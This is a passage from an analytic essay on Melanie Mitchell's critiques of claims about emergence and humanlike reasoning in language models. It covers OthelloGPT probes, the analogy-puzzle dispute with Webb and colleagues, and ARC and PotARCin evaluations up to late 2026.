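Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recalls that this did not impress her, because a powerful probe might itself work out the board from a record of the moves, without the model having done so. Then Neel Nanda, a researcher now at Google DeepMind, labelled the tiles "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove his result and failed. She changed her mind about the probes and now says she is "quite impressed" by the work.

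A probe can still find information that the network never uses, so Nanda's team altered the activity that encoded the board. The network's predicted moves changed to match. Li's team had done similar experiments, and *Emergent World Representations*, their original paper, states that the internal board can be used to control the output.

In 2024, a group of students in a training programme run by Nanda examined how the network works out the board and found many local rules. One neuron, for example, responded when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied, and it marked three squares as "yours". Some rules were unreliable or contradicted others, but together they nearly always gave the right board. The students called this a "bag of heuristics". Mitchell suspects that such a network, unlike a person, could not easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board.

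In the 2025 paper, Mitchell and the Krakauers conclude that OthelloGPT may be a case of emergence, but they give two reasons for doubt. The internal board may be less compact than the original researchers implied, and there was "only weak evidence" that the network relied on it to choose moves. The first reason follows from their definition. The second is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's February 2025 post, where she wrote that Nanda's team had shown the board encoding to be causal, and the paper does not explain the change.

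*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and finds that all of them learn the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy. This later work strengthens the case by showing that the original result was not limited to one network. But high accuracy does not show that the models compute the board in a compact way, which is still in doubt.

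An experiment in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) comes closer to Mitchell's standard. It tracked small language models as they learned to copy a random sequence they had already seen once. After about 1 billion tokens of training they could barely do it, and by about 2.1 billion they did it well. Before the jump, a component that attends to the previous token had grown to around ten times its starting strength. A second component, which finds an earlier match and copies what came next, appeared together with the ability. A few measurements, rather than the values of as many as 410 million weights, were thus enough to predict what the network would do. This is the kind of internal reorganization Krakauer and colleagues want to see, but the skill was very simple and the change came from longer training, not a larger model.

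Their standard is demanding, but they accept that one image-recognition network met it when its weights changed to a new statistical pattern at a turning point in its error. For the broad abilities of LLMs, they cite research at Anthropic that found "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. This is evidence against a compact mechanism, but the complexity may partly reflect the tools used, and finding a complex description of a network doesn't show that no simpler one exists.

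### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but it cannot adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. Intelligence, in their sense, means using a few compact ideas to solve a wide range of problems, often by analogy. For example, the inverse-square law, under which a force or signal weakens with the square of distance, describes gravity but also applies to electricity and sound. They sum up this kind of intelligence as "less is more", and they think LLMs have at best shown emergent capability.

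They support this with an experiment on learning. Monkeys and people can both learn two sets of associations between arbitrary symbols by trial and error, and both develop a similar pattern of brain activity. A person who is told the rule can form that pattern within minutes. The three researchers write that nobody has yet shown that instruction can produce this kind of change in an LLM. Yet an LLM can start doing an unfamiliar task as soon as its prompt explains it, without any change to its weights. To tell whether this is comparable, researchers would have to check whether the instruction also reorganizes activity inside the network.

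Their view that intelligence is economical is a claim about minds that others may reject. Oddly, it implies that a system could solve every problem a person can and still not count as intelligent if it used too much computation. But economy matters in practice if compact ideas carry over to new situations more reliably than large collections of rules. Mitchell suspects that people form abstractions because their memory, speed and energy are limited, and that machines may need similar constraints.

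### Did AI "teach itself"?

Outside research, "emergent" often means that an AI system acquired a skill by itself. Senator Murphy made this claim about ChatGPT and chemistry in a tweet. He also wrote that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject. Mitchell went too far in rejecting the whole tweet, since no programmer had written the rules of chemistry into the system. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* she quotes his defence that he was "using shorthand" and knew that AI does not learn as a person does. But he left out the chemistry texts in the training data, which explain most of ChatGPT's ability in the subject.

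The same year, according to BuzzFeed News, the American television programme *60 Minutes* made a similar claim about languages, reporting that a Google system had learned Bengali without training in it. Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher, pointed out that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data for PaLM, the model in question. Google replied that it had never claimed otherwise, and that the achievement was PaLM's ability to translate and answer questions, which Google had not trained it to do. This claim is more defensible, because a model that learns two languages from separate texts and can then translate between them has done something worth explaining, even though it had training data in both.

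In *The one danger that should unite the US and China* (2025), the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman told a version of the story without naming a system. He quoted Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, as saying that developers realized one day that their AI could translate "without anyone ever programming it to do so". Mitchell responded that September in a newsletter post, "Magical Thinking on AI". According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she argued that training data explains such examples and that Friedman was treating the products of human data and fairly simple mechanisms as mysterious powers.

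Mundie's account of translation is less magical than the rest of the column. He compares the AI to a child who picks up languages from multilingual parents and says that it absorbed them "through exposure", which acknowledges the role of the data. But he also calls the superintelligent machines he expects "a new species", a phrase that Friedman takes up. Friedman writes that a leap in reasoning and creativity would "spontaneously occur" once networks had the right algorithm and enough size, data and electricity. Mitchell answers those claims well by pointing to the training data. However, this does not explain how a network turns exposure to two languages into the ability to translate between them, which is the question to investigate under her own definition of emergence.

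## Does passing a human test show a human-like ability?

A person who passes the bar exam can usually also explain a contract to a client, notice when a question makes no sense and remember last week's mistakes. The exam tests none of these abilities directly, but in people they tend to occur together. Mitchell argues that we can't assume they do in LLMs. In The Yale Review she points out that exams written for people also rely on the candidate not having memorized large parts of the internet. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it accurately measures the general ability it is meant to measure, and a test can be valid in this sense for people but not for machines. Bubeck had made much the same point about GPT-4's mock job interviews.

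People readily attribute thoughts and feelings to a program that uses language fluently, so they can easily overlook the possibility that it passed a human test without a human-like ability. Researchers call this habit the Eliza effect, after a 1960s chatbot. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a newsletter post based on her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Mitchell illustrates the habit with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling. The baby is probably happy, but the monkey's expression signals terror and the robot is running a program. Some scholars compare LLMs to libraries or markets, which give people access to what others know, rather than to individual minds. If that comparison is right, a test designed for individual minds, such as an IQ test, may not suit an LLM.

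### Clever Hans and the six principles

In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify composers, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Observers suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans also answered correctly when the trainer was away, and in 1904 an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, and with the questioner's face hidden from him. Hans failed in both cases. He had been stopping when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression, which Pfungst could not suppress even in his own face.

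A control experiment removes one possible cause and keeps everything else the same. Sending the trainer away had ruled out fraud on his part, but the other questioners' faces were still in view. Mitchell gave Quanta Magazine a modern example, an AI system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer them without the diagrams, because something in the wording of the questions was associated with the right answers.

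She published six principles for evaluating AI in *AI Magazine* in 2026:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in machines.
2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and run control experiments to test alternative explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether success is robust.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance on a test from the underlying competence.
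6. Analyse errors, and welcome negative results.

The fifth principle can count in a machine's favour. Babies under about nine months did not search for hidden objects, so Jean Piaget thought they did not know that the objects still existed. Many later psychologists thought the babies knew this but could not remember the object for long enough, or could not coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

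Mitchell's model for such research is a long debate about infants. In 2007 psychologists reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to a puppet that pushed it down. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes, and found that babies preferred whichever puppet appeared in the scenes with bouncing. The first team's lead researcher responded with new experiments in 2015. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too few debates like this, though she has taken part in one.

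### The dispute over analogies

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave four kinds of analogy problem to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, and to students at the University of California, Los Angeles. One kind was the letter-string puzzle that Hofstadter and Mitchell had used for Copycat. Another was a new puzzle, a three-by-three grid of digits with the bottom-right entry missing, modelled on a well-known picture test of reasoning. GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on the letter strings and of 40 students on the grids, though the best student solved every grid. It also tended to do worse on the same problems as the students did. The team concluded that such models had acquired an "emergent" ability to solve analogies, meaning one that had appeared without direct training.

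If GPT-3 had grasped the idea of a next letter, it should have coped with an unfamiliar alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested it with a scrambled alphabet that starts and ends like this:

x y l k w b f z t n … p d i c s e

GPT-3 did much worse than people on letter puzzles that use a reordered alphabet. Suppose that *n* follows *t* and *s* follows *c* in this alphabet. If *b f z t* changes to *b f z n*, how should *p d i c* change? The rule is to replace the last letter with the next one, so the answer is *p d i s*. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet by mistake would say *p d i d*.

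*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) found a similar weakness. Lewis and Mitchell followed it with a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in a journal in 2025. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2 to 20 letters, made others out of symbols, and gave the puzzles to 263 people and three GPT models. They also moved the blank in the digit grids, replaced the digits with symbols, and changed the order of the answers in a test that asks which of two stories is more like a third.

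| Problems | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, all alphabets together | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| Digit grids, original form | 72% | not tested | 81% | 81% |
| Digit grids, blank moved | 77% | not tested | 48% | 48% |
| Digit grids, symbols for digits | 70% | not tested | 79% | 79% |
| Stories, right answer first | 78% | not tested | not tested | 100% |
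| Stories, right answer second | 78% | not tested | not tested | 72% |

On the simplest letter strings, people did about as well with unfamiliar alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models got worse, especially with symbols. The gap was smaller on harder puzzles, where the solver also had to apply the rule to, say, doubled letters or a reversed sequence. On these, people averaged 36% and GPT-3 33%. On the grid puzzles, replacing digits with symbols barely affected the models, so their success did not depend on familiar numbers. The story test used only 18 problems, so its percentages are rough.

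Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to the first Lewis and Mitchell study. They argued that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to work out each letter's position, and that language models are bad at counting. The failures would then show a problem with counting and would not refute the claim about analogy. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it to use code for counting. It then did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. The result held for a new scrambled alphabet that the team made, so memorized answers cannot explain it.

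GPT-4 with code still got 50 of 120 puzzles wrong. It made no mistakes in ten attempts when the last letter moved one step, as in the example above. It failed all 20 puzzles that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, although 16 of those answers fitted another valid rule. Webb's team reported that people's results varied across puzzle types in a broadly similar way, and that people's errors also often fitted another rule.

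Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation. A person can see that *s* comes after *c* without knowing that *c* is the 24th letter. They had also already tested the models on this step, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time. For puzzles that move one step, this is strong evidence against the counting explanation. The code may also have done more than count, because it turned *b f z t* → *b f z n* into 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, and a model has seen a great many sequences like that.

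The exchange established that GPT models of 2023 and early 2024, working without tools, were much less robust than people on simple analogies. It also established that GPT-4 with code could solve some puzzles it cannot have memorized, so memorization does not fully explain its performance. Trouble with counting does not obviously explain the failures on the stories or the digit grids. The grid failures might still have a cause other than weak reasoning, since a blank in the last position lets a model continue the text, as it was trained to do. Neither team tested the later "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024), which Mitchell co-wrote, also found that LLMs struggled to transfer analogies the way people do.

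### Right answers and intended rules

Reasoning models became known for their results on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet created in 2019 to measure a humanlike form of general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) found a large gap between people and GPT-4 on ConceptARC, a simpler set in which each puzzle is based on one idea, such as inside and outside. A year later, OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% on ARC itself, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

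Mitchell's group then asked whether such models find the rule that the puzzle's designer had in mind. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 ConceptARC puzzles to three reasoning models, which had to state their rule as well as produce the grid. The models received each puzzle either as an image or, as is usual in ARC tests, as rows of numbers standing for colours. These are the results when the models could also run Python code:

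| Solver | Correct grids, from numbers | Correct grids, from images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 29% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 6% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 7% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73% | about 7% |

In the last column, the models answered from numbers and people answered from images. In one puzzle, Gemini found a rule that fitted all the examples but produced the wrong grid on the test. The intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This failed because the colour numbers were arbitrary.

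Accuracy overstated the models' ability to abstract when they worked from numbers, but understated it when they worked from images. With images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%, often because it misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object.

The comparison with people has weaknesses. The models were given numbers where people saw colours, and nobody has checked whether people given numbers would take the same shortcuts. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave alongside correct answers. When they ran a sample of puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half the cases. A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer, though the models' stated rules matched their grids more than 90% of the time. The study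 still shows that a correct grid is weak evidence that a model used the intended concept, at least for these 2025 models.

NeurIPS accepted that paper for its 2026 conference, along with a second, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which uses newer models. *PotARCin* is based on the idea that a person who has learned a rule can use it in several ways. It gives a model five tasks for each rule: write a program for it, judge whether five new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. On 400 public ARC puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89% in the ordinary way. The five models tested each passed all five tasks on only 21 to 58% of puzzles, which was 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores.

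Part of that fall is arithmetic, as with the five-digit sums, because a model with an 85% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 44% chance of passing them all. To separate this effect from the effect of variety, the researchers compared five different tests with five repetitions of the same one, using puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed. The different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, not much more than the 20.2% for the repetitions. Claude and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 both passed all five tests on about 38% of puzzles, although Claude had solved 88% in the ordinary way and Kimi only 63%.

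The paper also reports that models contradict rules they have written correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. A correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, so that figure is less revealing than it looks. It does show that many failures came after the model had been able to write down the rule.

On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least one colleague who had not designed it could solve it, but they did not give people the five tests. Without that comparison, the low scores may reflect a gap between models and people, or the tests may just be very hard.

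### The ARC scores of 2026

Ordinary ARC scores have risen quickly. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in "ARC-AGI-2" that o3 scored 3% on that harder version of the test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March 2026, uses interactive environments instead of fixed grids. At its launch, people could solve all of the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

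These results show that AI can solve such puzzles, but not whether Astra uses the concepts that a person would, or whether it could also repair a faulty example or work backwards. The 30-point difference between the two setups could mean that the standard setup hid an ability Astra had, much as images hid some of what o3 had worked out. It could also mean that the adapted setup did part of the work intended for the model. Running weaker models with the same help would be a useful control. For ARC-AGI-2, a simpler check would be to change which number stands for which colour, since Beger and colleagues found preliminary signs that earlier models relied on the standard numbering.

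### Does Mitchell move the goalposts?

Critics could accuse Mitchell of raising the standard each time machines meet it. In 2024 she said that no machine came near people on ARC. After o3 came near them, her group also asked for the intended rule, and then for five different uses of it. In her keynote post she writes that people who publish negative results are called "AI skeptics" or "AI deniers" and told that their findings are not worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. She replies that it is hard to do science when people treat scepticism as bad and use speculation about the future to reject studies of present systems. She says she wants more rigorous methods, not harder benchmarks.

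The record mostly supports her. She was already asking for more than accuracy before o3 appeared. She published "Evaluating understanding on conceptual abstraction benchmarks" in 2022, and in 2023 her group designed ConceptARC to test each concept in many different settings. Her methods have also sometimes favoured the models, as when they revealed correct rules behind o3's failures with images. o3's score prompted claims about humanlike reasoning, which accuracy alone could not establish.

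The charge is stronger against PotARCin. Requiring five kinds of success is fair only if people who solve the puzzle can usually meet that standard, and the paper assumes they can without measuring it. The objection that AI is progressing quickly is also stronger than Mitchell allows when someone uses an old result to describe current systems. Fast progress does not make a study of o3 wrong, but it limits what the study can show about Astra.

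### "Jagged intelligence"

That limit matters for "Jagged Intelligence", Mitchell's essay of June 2026. The term describes systems that do very well on some problems and fail on others that seem similar. She writes that one skill can often predict related ones in people, but may not in AI. One of her examples is a problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this one made several models do much worse.

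Mitchell does not say which models failed. The example comes from "GSM-Symbolic", a paper that first appeared in October 2024, so the models were at least 20 months old when her essay came out. Her other examples are older. GPT-4's poor results on new programming problems date from 2023, and an image classifier that treated rulers as a sign of skin cancer dates from 2018. She writes that unhumanlike failures "have not gone away", but she gives no results for the models of 2026 on any of these tests. The kiwi problem is so old that it is poor evidence about current systems, though some of them might still get it wrong.

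PotARCin is better evidence, because it found large differences between related skills in models released in 2026. Krakauer's finding that models' benchmark scores rise and fall together does not contradict this. A model that beats its rivals in mathematics will probably beat them in coding too, but a model that can solve a puzzle may still fail to recognize someone else's wrong solution to it. On the 50 new puzzles, even the best model at that task accepted 47% of the wrong solutions people produced.
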